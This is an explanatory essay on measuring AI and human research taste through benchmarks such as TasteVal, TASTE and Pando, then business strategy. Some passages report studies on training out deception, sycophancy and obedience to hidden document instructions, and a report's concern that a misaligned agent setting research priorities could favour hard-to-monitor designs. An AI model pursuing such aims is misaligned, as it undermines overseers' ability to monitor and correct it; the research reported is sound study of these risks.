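A developer with a new app can't tell whether the idea was good until customers respond. Scientists may wait much longer, because others can take years to find a use for a result. But within a research project, scientists can learn within hours whether many of their decisions were good, especially in machine learning, where an experiment often ends in a single score. Even so, Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most tests of research judgement have relied on finished papers instead of new experiments.

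Research taste covers choosing a problem, choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Suppose a team wants to train a small language model on a tenth of a huge collection of web pages in nine languages. The team has to decide that selecting text is a problem worth working on, then choose experiments, such as giving every language an equal share of the text or removing spam first. If the version without spam scores slightly better, the team has to judge whether removing spam helped or the difference was luck. Researchers have measured the choice and interpretation of experiments together, by running the experiments and comparing the outcomes. For the choice of problem, they have only compared judgements with experts' opinions or with citations.

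### A researcher who writes no code

The task with nine languages comes from TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn built to compare how well AI models design experiments. They published this task as an example, but it isn't one of the test's eight tasks, which they keep secret so that models can't learn the answers. Those eight include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and predicting human preferences.

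The model under test acts as the Researcher. It reads the task, looks at the data, searches the web and describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers without interpreting them. In the example task, the Researcher might ask for about 55 million tokens from each language. The collection has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the Researcher also has to say what to do when the text in a language runs out, such as repeating its pages. If a description leaves out something this important, the Coder does not fill the gap, and the Researcher has to submit a more complete one.

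After each experiment, the Researcher sees the result's score on one dataset. The final score comes from another dataset that the Researcher never sees. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor for AI work, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Thinking time does not count toward the 40 hours.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts first spent 4 to 16 hours reading about their field, then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline for that task.

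### The compute multiplier

To compare a model with the baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn calculate a *compute multiplier*,

$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{processor hours the expert needs to reach a score}}{\text{processor hours the model needs to reach it}},$$

using the final score of whichever run did worse. Suppose the expert finishes after 40 hours with a score of 1.0, and a model passes 1.0 after 20 hours. The model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a weaker model ends its 40 hours at 0.6, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. For models far from the experts' level, Jaffe and Sherburn compare with another model closer to them and then convert the result.

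The table shows some of the results. The last column gives the final score on a scale where a deliberately simple solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
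| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |

A multiplier of 2.3 means that Opus 5.5 typically needed about 17 hours to do what took the best expert 40. The expert needed about 3 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost \$282, compared with \$9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay.

The comparison disadvantages the models in one respect, because it sets their average run against the best of two or more experts. But the interval reflects differences between tasks and between runs of a model, while treating the experts' results as fixed, so it leaves out the chance that other experts would have done better. The multipliers for single tasks often differ by factors of ten or more, so an average over eight tasks (seven for Opus 5.5, which refused one) is a poor predictor for any particular problem.

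Opus 5.5 more than doubled the experts' efficiency, but its final score was only 14% higher. Both can be true because progress usually slows during a run. Suppose an expert reaches 0.95 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model whose score is always about 5% higher will reach 1.0 after 20 hours, so its efficiency multiplier is 2. The better planner is worth a doubling to a team that wants the same result sooner, but only 5% to a team that wants the best result it can get by the deadline.

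The trend also depends on the measure. The leading models' compute multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. Their final score doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

The multiplier can also mislead, because more computing doesn't always make up for poor taste. The figures for o1 and Opus 5.5 differ by a factor of 33, but o1 wouldn't necessarily catch up with 33 times as many hours. Older models like o1 often failed to improve much on their first solution and spent the rest of the run adjusting its settings.

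The results show that the planner matters a great deal in this kind of research, but they cover only half of the swap comparison. Jaffe and Sherburn never replaced the Coder. They expect that a newer one could raise the scores, but they did not measure by how much.

### Giving instructions and thinking ahead

A researcher who never sees the code might miss something useful in it. To check this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both the researcher's job and the Coder's. Its multiplier was 0.80 when it worked alone and 0.84 when it directed the Coder, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When it worked alone, it cost about half as much and did about three times as many training runs, but it scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to pursue improvements that were only noise. This test had one model directing a copy of itself, so it is weak evidence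 about people who direct a system that works very differently from them.

The experts had trouble giving instructions at first. A monitor, also an AI model, checked every description before the Coder saw it, and it rejected 5.6 of an expert's descriptions per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Three-quarters of the rejections were for leaving out something the Coder needed to know. The experts improved with practice, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten processor hours than in the first ten. A rejection used no processor time, so it didn't directly lower the multiplier, but it took up the expert's time. Writing a complete subgoal seems to be a skill that takes people some hours to learn, even when they know the subject well.

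Thinking longer also helped. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the medium setting and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking while an experiment ran, until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment was over. The model began to write down numerical predictions before seeing results and to list reasons for stopping an experiment early. With this extra thinking, it was 1.38 times as efficient as at the highest normal setting and cost 53% more, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so this improvement may be luck. The results give some support to Gans and Goldfarb's idea that a planner freed from other tasks will plan better, at least for a planner that can think for as long as an experiment runs.

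### Reading the results

Jaffe and Sherburn did not score interpretation separately, but they read some of the transcripts. The strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between repeats of the same training run, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 still had the higher multiplier, so it must have made up for this elsewhere, perhaps by choosing better experiments.

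A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment. To test how well models can do this, Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from earlier runs and asked models to predict the scores. They measured each error as a fraction of the typical change from one experiment to the next. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives a slightly different score. The newest models' error was about halfway between these two figures. Their predictions are therefore useful but far from good enough to replace the experiments.

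### How much depends on a clean score

Scoring a solution in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes, and the scores have little noise. In 40 hours, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments, using the results of each to choose the next. Repeated attempts can partly replace foresight in this setting. A company deciding how to train its next large model may get only one full attempt, which occupies thousands of processors for weeks. It can run smaller experiments first, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one.

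Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on having many attempts. They recalculated the results as if every run had ended early, at limits from 10 to 40 hours. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier between 2.0 and 2.4 at every limit, and the order of the models hardly changed. But even ten hours is enough for several experiments, and each experiment still ended in a reliable score.

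They also tested four tasks without a clear score. They withheld the scoring rule, the scores and the data used to check progress, and told the Researcher only that somebody would score the final result. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts never tried this version, so their performance might have fallen just as much.

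Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and collected similar public data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data to test on, but scores on that data often predicted the final score poorly. Much of the planning in ordinary research is finding a measure that tracks what one cares about, and the normal version of TasteVal provides that measure to the Researcher.

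The winning methods were also fairly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature and sort 540 solutions by how new they were. A solution was *tuned* if it followed a known recipe, *composed* if it combined known parts in a new way, *modified* if it changed the structure of a part, and *invented* if it included a part that did not exist in the literature. The model found no invented solutions, even after it examined about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs, including failures.

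This may reflect the tasks more than AI. The human experts' solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so the experts invented nothing either. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for an invention to improve results, or good combinations of known parts may be enough for problems of this size. In either case, the multiplier measures skill at combining and adjusting known methods and provides no evidence about who would do better where known methods are not enough.

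TasteVal also assigns every Researcher a problem. If one team works twice as fast as another on a problem that matters half as much, the two teams produce the same value, but the compute multiplier measures only speed. Jaffe and Sherburn say they did not measure the choice of problem.

### Taste in forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasters expect taste to decide how fast AI research goes once AI systems do all the coding. The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, makes this precise. It defines

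$$\text{research effort}=T\times X,$$

where $X$ is the throughput of experiments and $T$ is taste, the average value a researcher gets from each experiment. Doubling taste therefore counts for as much as doubling the number of experiments.

Throughput depends on coding labour $L$ and on computing power for experiments $C$:

$$X=\left(\alpha\,C^{\,\zeta\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

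Here $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, $\zeta$ is 0.65 by default, and $\rho$ is about −0.155 in the modellers' median estimate. The formula already accounts for diminishing returns from adding coders. This $\rho$ implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. Because that is below 1, even unlimited coding labour can raise throughput only up to a ceiling set by computing power. The formula does not cap the gains from taste, though the full model limits how good taste can become.

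Because $\zeta$ is 0.65, doubling the number of processors multiplies throughput by at most $2^{0.65}$, or 1.57. A company would need at least 2.9 times as many processors to gain as much as it would from doubling taste. TasteVal's multiplier fits this definition of taste fairly well because it measures time saved on the same hardware, so a planner with a multiplier of 2 is worth more than a doubling of processors.

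The value of a good human planner depends mainly on the gap between ordinary and excellent researchers. The model sets the taste of a median researcher at 1 and that of one at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7. It assumes that each standard deviation of skill multiplies taste by the same factor, about 1.5, so a researcher at the 90th percentile has a taste of about 1.7.

The evidence for such numbers is thin. The modellers cite a survey with 12 responses and warn readers not to put much weight on it. They used the answers to check whether the gains per standard deviation were about the same at the top of the range as in the middle, and found that they were. But the survey collected opinions about how much better some researchers are, and nobody gave excellent and median researchers the same computing power and compared what they achieved. TasteVal comes closer to such an experiment, and its experts'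 results varied widely. However, it had only about three experts per task, which is too few to show how far the best in the world exceed the median.

Pay is no better as a measure of taste, because a small difference in skill can be worth a lot of money to a company with a large budget. If someone's choices make \$1 billion of experiments a year 5% more productive, those choices are worth \$50 million a year, even though the ratio of taste is only 1.05. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* estimates that annual pay ranges from around \$50,000 for postdocs to over \$30 million for the most sought-after researchers, and it calls vastly superior skill the "naive explanation" for the gap.

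If the ratio of 3.7 is right, whether better planning or better execution would help more depends on the gain from unlimited coding labour. The modellers' 90% interval for that gain runs from 2-fold to 201-fold. Replacing all the median researchers with top ones would help more than unlimited coding labour if the true gain is 2-fold, but far less if it is 201-fold. Planning eventually becomes the limit because of how the model is structured, but the estimates are too uncertain to show how soon.

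The model may also understate the importance of a few good planners, because it treats a company's taste as the average of its researchers' taste. If 299 researchers have a taste of 1 and one has a taste of 3.7, the average is only 1.009. But if that one person chooses the direction for everyone, the effect could be much larger, and so could the effect of a bad choice by whoever is in charge. The modellers had meant to replace the average but did not get to it in time.

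Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the model. As software improves, further improvements become harder to find, but better software also produces AI with better taste. If taste grows fast enough to outweigh the extra difficulty, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more processors or coding. This happened in 51% of simulations with parameters chosen in August 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, and in 88% when Jaffe and Sherburn replaced his estimate of how fast taste improves with their own.

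They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the fast trend since December 2025 continues, that the multiplier grows as fast in large-scale research as on their small tasks, and that AI improves as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments. They had no data on the last assumption. Kokotajlo and two of his fellow modellers also supported the design of TasteVal, so the test and the model are not fully independent.

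### Citations and expert opinion as substitutes for outcomes

The value of choosing one problem over another is hard to measure, because someone would have to pursue both and wait for the consequences. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes TastyBench, a small benchmark that uses papers whose consequences are partly known. It uses "citation velocity", the rate at which a paper gains citations, as a stand-in for what the researchers call strategic taste.

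They collected early-2024 papers about training language models with reinforcement learning, and kept the 38 that proposed new methods. They had a model reduce each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results, then asked other models to compare the ideas in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1 were about equally bad at predicting which papers would gain citations faster. When Gemini could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking correlated with the true one at 0.525.

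This shows that those 2025 models could not foresee which of these ideas other researchers would take up. It is weaker evidence about whether they could pick the better idea, because papers also gain citations when their authors are famous or did the work well. The study also included only papers with at least 20 citations, so it left out ideas that led nowhere. Telling a good problem from a hopeless one may be easier than ranking 38 fairly successful papers.

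PreScience, a benchmark from the research institute Ai2, also compares AI with the published record. Models forecast which teams will form, which earlier work they will build on, what they will contribute and how much impact it will have. In a simulated year of AI research, the models' contributions were less diverse and less novel than those of real researchers. The shortfall came from how the models produced contributions, rather than how they picked teams or earlier work. If this holds more widely, AI systems that chose their own research problems might all choose similar ones, and extra attempts would then add little.

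In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton compared models with the opinions of living experts on AI safety research, where answers often can't be checked because the questions concern AI systems that don't exist yet. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers rated them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who rated it separately, then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them.

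At first, two researchers who rated the same pair of proposals preferred the same one 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. If ratings follow a normal distribution, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between the two researchers' ratings. If each rating also reflects the proposal's true value plus an independent error, that correlation is the square of a single researcher's validity, so the validity is about 0.3. By the selection formula, a planner with that validity gets less than a third of the gain that perfect foresight would bring. The estimate is rough, because chance alone could have lowered the agreement to 53% from 58%, which would imply a validity of 0.5. If the researchers shared mistakes, the true validity would be lower.

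Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement was 68% where a researcher was still strongly confident. Baig and colleagues therefore built their benchmark from strongly confident ratings that differed by at least two points. On the 92 resulting pairs, they estimate that other researchers would choose the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time.

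Even that 60% is weak evidence of judgement. If all 19 models in the comparison had guessed on the 92 pairs, the best of them would be expected to get about 60% right. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests that its score was more than luck. The models often changed their answers when the two proposals appeared in the opposite order, and they gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Anthropic, which published the benchmark, thinks future models could close the gap.

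A model that matched the experts could save them time by giving the feedback they would have given. But nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether the preferred ones would have led to better research. It also can't show that a model is a better judge than the experts, because it counts every disagreement with them as a mistake. In recorded discussions, the most common cause of disagreement, at 23%, was that researchers expected different outcomes, such as how widely a technique would work. Experiments could settle some of these disputes, but not the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

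In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its makers points out that tests of taste are easier to build where a clear metric exists, and expects AI developers to use such tests to improve their models. Models would then first become good at choosing experiments that can be scored quickly. If so, human choices would add most on problems whose results are hard to judge, although the ten safety researchers' first ratings suggest that humans are not very reliable there either.

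## Research: human direction compared with the AI's own

One way to test human direction is to give the same AI system the same job twice, once with a human setting the direction and once without. This is more direct than asking experts to rate proposals, and it is the planner's half of the swap comparison. Several teams ran versions of this test in 2026 and got conflicting results, which seem to depend largely on whether the job comes with a score that the system can use to check its own work.

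### Jobs that come with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. The three researchers picked ten kinds of behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They chose three to five benchmarks as targets for each.

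Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve on just one of them.

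They also paid 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, to spend up to eight hours each writing down a method. This produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs with one human idea each. The agent in each run had to implement the idea faithfully and try to improve it, but after giving it a fair try, the agent could switch to something that clearly worked better. In 30 comparison runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both groups used the same AI model, target models, benchmarks, computing budget and survey of earlier research.

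The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents on the same team five different human ideas did not help either.

The agents' best methods also beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had only one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, while the human figure is the best of only about four ideas per behaviour. If all the ideas were independent draws from one normal distribution, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas.

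The comparison between the two groups of runs is fairer, but it doesn't show that human ideas are useless. The agents in both groups read a survey of existing human research and followed it closely. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a single approach from the literature. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once. The comparison also tests only who should choose the starting point, and an agent that can run dozens of half-hour trials has plenty of time to recover from a poor one.

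People had also chosen what to measure, and when agents worked toward only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The results apply to failures that somebody has already defined and built tests for. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to check.

A human can also change what an AI system investigates without raising its score. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, built a system that studies how a simulated four-legged robot can learn to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They ran two versions of it over eleven lines of research. In one, the agents consulted a database of one researcher's values and habits of reasoning whenever they had to decide what to read, try or analyse, while in the other they decided for themselves. Both versions had the same starting points, training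 data, rules and scoring. Before every experiment, the agents in both had to write down a prediction and the result that would refute it.

The score was a success rate out of 100, with extra weight given to crowded surroundings. The best controller trained without the recorded taste scored 91.0, and the best one trained with it scored 88.5. With the taste, the system also devised a filter that corrects a finished controller's movements when a collision is likely. The filter raised one controller's score from 87.5 to 92.4, the highest with or without the taste, but the researchers had chosen the best of five settings using the same tests that produced the score. By one count, five lines of research beat their starting points with the taste and four did without it. By a stricter count, two did with the taste and three without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the taste did not improve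 scores.

The taste did influence which experiments the agents ran. With it, they tried changing a controller's behaviour after training, as the filter does, in five of 45 experiments. Without it, they tried this in none of 34, and they also wasted effort repeating one another's work. Agents in seven lines of research separately found that the training data was flawed because the expert they were copying never stepped sideways. Agents in only one line acted on this, and they produced the controller that scored 91.0. With the taste, the system carried lessons from one line to another, but a shared notebook might have done this equally well. The failed experiments that used the most resources also came from the database's proposals, and its numerical predictions were often wrong.

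A different person operated each version, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the taste from the effect of the operator. Both versions also already contained much of the researcher's taste, in the weighting of the score and the demand for predictions that could fail, so Zhang and colleagues could measure only what the database added.

*Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (Min, Uzunalioglu and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a project at Nokia Bell Labs in which AI agents built search systems to match reports of telecom faults with documents that help resolve them. The researchers told some agents which techniques the company's own best system used and told others nothing, but this made almost no difference. Some agents ignored the information, including the one that achieved the best result. Its system listed a correct document first for 34.3% of queries, compared with 38.0%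 for the company's system, which used three techniques that the agent had not tried.

The agents' work took about ten weeks and the humans' work about ten months. Without explicit guidance, the agents mostly adjusted standard settings such as the learning rate, so the researchers had to tell them what else they could change. Min and colleagues recommend that humans direct such projects. But they never ordered an agent to use the three techniques, so their comparison shows the effect of providing information, not of setting a subgoal.

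### A log of every human input

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) includes a record of everything humans told an AI agent during 25.5 hours of research. Pando is a test of methods for looking inside language models. The researchers train small models to follow a hidden rule, such as one about which cars to buy. A program then has to predict a model's decisions from ten examples, usually with some information about what happens inside the model. The researchers had Claude Code improve such a program, and it produced 78 versions.

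Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.4% on the models used during development. On other kinds of decision, the final program scored 80.6%, compared with 79.2% for the best existing method, a difference within the margin of error. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts and found no fundamentally new source of information about the models.

Humans gave the agent 22 inputs. Fifteen concerned setup, restarts and record-keeping, three concerned code that humans had changed, one clarified a rule, and only three concerned the direction of the research. Zhong and colleagues report that no human input pointed the agent toward any of the nine breakthroughs they list.

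This claim is narrower than it sounds. The first item on the list is the starting program, for which humans had picked the two sources of information. The last is a bug fix that did not change the accuracy. Humans also chose the score and made testing five times faster by rewriting the test code. The second breakthrough was possible only because they let the AI change files that had been off limits.

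The three research suggestions had mixed results. The agent was stuck after 21 experiments with small changes when a human told it to try more radical approaches. It then devised the first version that beat the best existing method. Nearly seven hours later, a call for ground-breaking ideas led to four and a half hours of experiments that all made the program worse. The third suggestion, to try a method the agent had considered and put aside, also failed.

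So the most useful human contribution was noticing that the agent was stuck. The human didn't need to know what the agent should do instead, unlike in Nguyen's project on galaxies, where a general request to reconsider the design achieved nothing. But Zhong and colleagues didn't run the agent without human input for comparison, so it might have changed course on its own.

### Deciding what to measure

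People had chosen the score in all of these projects. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent could design a benchmark itself. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote ten tasks for testing AI research agents and revised them over ten rounds. After each round, it saw how well two models, one of them another copy of Muse Spark, had done on the tasks. The aim was to make the tasks hard. Since faults can also make a task hard, AI judges rejected any version with problems such as impossible requirements or invented sources.

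The researchers varied how much direction a human gave at the start. The two benchmarks made with direction test whether an AI system can tell if an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the reviewer's criticism. For the benchmark made without direction, the agent picked its own subject. The table shows models' scores out of 100 on the best version of each benchmark, and a lower score means a harder benchmark. Nemotron and Claude Opus 5 were not involved in the revisions.

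| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

A second benchmark, on avoiding research ideas that have already failed, was also harder with detailed direction. The effect on Opus 5 was much smaller than on the first benchmark, with its score falling from 90.7 with one sentence from the human to 84.4 with detailed direction.

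Li and colleagues conclude that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in forming the idea. Their figures suggest, more specifically, that stating the idea in a sentence helped fairly little, while working out how to turn it into good tasks helped a lot. This is uncertain because the detailed instructions came with sources that a human had selected, and either could explain the improvement. Also, only one run had no human direction, and it was on a different subject, which may have been easier.

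A third benchmark allowed a cleaner comparison. Its tasks involve repairing mistakes in code that make a model train badly without causing an error message. After five rounds that began with detailed direction, the agent had stopped making progress. The researchers then split the project into two copies and, in one of them, told the agent to make the job take several hours, use complete files instead of excerpts, and judge a repair by how the program behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the final benchmark from the copy with these instructions and 88.1 on the one from the copy without them. Nemotron scored 48.8 and 83.8. Both copies used the same agent, subject and sources, but each was run only once, so luck may have contributed to the difference.

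The three instructions were about approach, not what to measure. Decisions about approach are part of the plan, but these were far more concrete than a choice of research topic.

A harder benchmark also may not be more useful. The AI judges that approved the tasks were the same model that wrote them, and the main results measure only difficulty. Li and colleagues say they don't yet know how to delegate deciding which problems are meaningful enough to make difficult. They expect the gap between directed and undirected runs to change as models improve.

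### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Another way to compare human and AI planners is to have the same kind of worker carry out ideas from both. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and gave each one idea for a project on language models. Humans had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the other 24. The researchers chose topics they knew but were assigned ideas at random, and they did not know whether their idea came from a human or the AI.

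They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Reviewers who also did not know the source then rated the results from 1 to 10. In an earlier study, other experts had rated only the ideas.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
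| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Their scores then fell significantly more and ended up below those of the human ideas, but this final difference was not significant when each idea counted once. The results are therefore stronger evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas than that the human ideas were better.

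One reason for the fall is that experts who read only a proposal often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see that it had barely improved on a simple alternative or used too much computing power. The AI ideas were also less practical. Six called for people to rate a model's answers, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. But leaving these six out did not change the conclusions.

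An idea's score before execution correlated only weakly with its score afterwards on most measures. The correlation was moderately negative for how exciting the AI ideas seemed. By the selection formula, a person who picks the most promising-looking idea from such a list gains little over picking at random. This is a problem for Drexler's proposal that AI systems suggest options and humans choose among them, at least when the options are untried research ideas.

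Si and colleagues studied only techniques for writing better prompts, because researchers could test these within three months. Models have also improved since the study, and o1 scores far below the models of 2026 on TasteVal. A current model's ideas might hold up better, so the study is weak evidence about how today's AI planners compare with humans.

### Letting the agent choose the question

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, went further and let an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol choose a research question, do the study on a laptop and write the paper. To avoid showing only successes, Fujimura reported five consecutive runs, made up of a pilot and the four runs after the design was settled. No human gave the agent research advice during these runs, though other AI models criticised its candidate questions and reviewed its first draft. AI reviewers judged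 the final papers at or near the standard of a workshop, which is usually easier to get into than a main conference. The study included no human-chosen questions for comparison.

Humans still shaped the choice beforehand. The agent proposed and rejected questions by following a procedure of about 2,400 words that Fujimura had developed over 13 trial runs. In those runs, changing the one or two sentences that set the research area tended to change the topics a great deal.

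In one run restricted to computer science, for example, seven of the 15 questions the agent proposed concerned storage, compression or similar topics. The instructions had limited its storage, and it seems to have drawn these topics from its own working conditions. Fujimura then removed the restriction to computer science and added a sentence suggesting societal problems that could be studied with open data. Fourteen of the next 15 questions concerned such problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of pollutants in drinking water. Other instructions also changed between trials, so Fujimura does not present the trials as controlled comparisons.

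The agent also tended to repeat itself. Two trial runs that could not see each other's work had seven pairs of matching questions, which fits the lack of variety Ai2 found with PreScience.

A single sentence of human direction barely improved one of the benchmarks that Li and colleagues' agent built, but another appears to have determined which field Fujimura's agent worked in. The value of a sentence that determines the field depends on how much more valuable one field is than another, which neither study measured.

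### Who sets priorities at AI companies

AI companies now use agents for much of their own research, but people still choose the main directions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' statements. It is a November report from Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI. The companies publish their own figures voluntarily and each uses its own measures, so the figures are hard to check or compare.

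Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On a six-level scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy, the company rates more than 90% of the work at or above the level where agents do large parts of a job under close human direction and people still make the decisions. OpenAI says its research organisation uses 5.7 working days of agent effort for every working day of human labour, but this figure doesn't show who decides what the agents work on.

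Pistillo and colleagues divide the companies' research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and find that the companies have delegated decisions least. People still set the higher-level directions and make consequential choices, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues also take the rise to 26% as a sign that important decisions are increasingly passing to agents. The figure alone doesn't establish this, because an agent can lead a project by choosing all its experiments after a person has chosen its aim. In an Anthropic project that Pistillo and colleagues cite, the agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role left for a human was setting the direction.

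Companies have a reason to hand more of these decisions to AI. Anthropic reports that Claude spends around 80% of its session time waiting for human input. Removing all of that waiting would make the sessions up to five times as fast, by Amdahl's formula. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI companies expect that, between 2027 and 2028, agents will develop their own successors without human involvement.

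But the waiting time shows only that human input is slow. None of the studies above measured how much value a company would lose if an agent chose the projects.

Pistillo and colleagues are more concerned about safety. If an agent with harmful aims set research priorities, it could favour designs that make future models harder to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. They think reviewers would find this harder to detect in a high-level decision than in a narrow task, partly because people who no longer choose the goals may not know which goals the agents are pursuing.

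## Companies: choice of strategy and quality of management

Researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about whether it matters more for a company to choose the right business or to run it well. A company's strategy is its highest-level plan, covering which customers to serve, with what products, and how. Everyday management includes keeping machines running, tracking faults and deciding whom to promote. To the owner this is mostly execution, although a factory manager would call much of it planning.

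### The case for choosing a different position

Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, made the best-known argument for the importance of choosing a strategy. *What Is Strategy?* (Porter, 1996) distinguishes *operational effectiveness*, performing similar activities better than rivals do, from *strategic positioning*, performing different activities or performing similar ones in a different way. The *productivity frontier* is the most value a company can deliver at a given cost with the best available technology, skills and management techniques. A wasteful company, far from the frontier, can cut costs and improve quality at the same time, but a company at the frontier has to give up one to get the other. For example, when Honda wanted a cheaper Civic in 1995, it had to use simpler rear brakes and cheaper seat fabric.

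Porter thinks operational effectiveness is necessary but seldom gives a company a lasting advantage. Rivals copy good techniques, often with the help of consultants. Companies that study the same best practices and outsource to the same suppliers also become more alike, until they all compete in the same way. His example is commercial printing in the United States, where the large firms bought the same new presses, ran them faster and used smaller crews. Most of the benefit went to customers and equipment makers. R.R. Donnelley, the industry leader, had a profit margin consistently above 7% in the 1980s, but it fell below 4.6% in 1995.

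Suppose two printers each charge \$107 for a job that costs them \$100. One buys a press that lowers its cost to \$80, charges \$105 and earns \$25 per job. Then the other buys the same press, and competition pushes the price down to \$85. Each printer now earns \$5 per job, down from \$7, and customers save \$22. Better execution created \$20 of value per job, but the printers kept none of it. So the swap comparison can produce different results for a company's profit and for the value it creates, depending on whether rivals can get the same worker. The gains from an AI system that anyone can rent are likely to go to customers in the same way.

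Porter argues that a distinctive position is harder to copy because its parts depend on one another. Southwest Airlines flew short routes between midsize cities and smaller airports. It served no meals, assigned no seats and transferred no baggage to other airlines, so it could turn a plane around in 15 minutes and offer frequent flights with fewer planes. A full-service airline that wanted the same speed would have had to drop services its other passengers expected. Continental Lite tried to imitate Southwest and failed badly.

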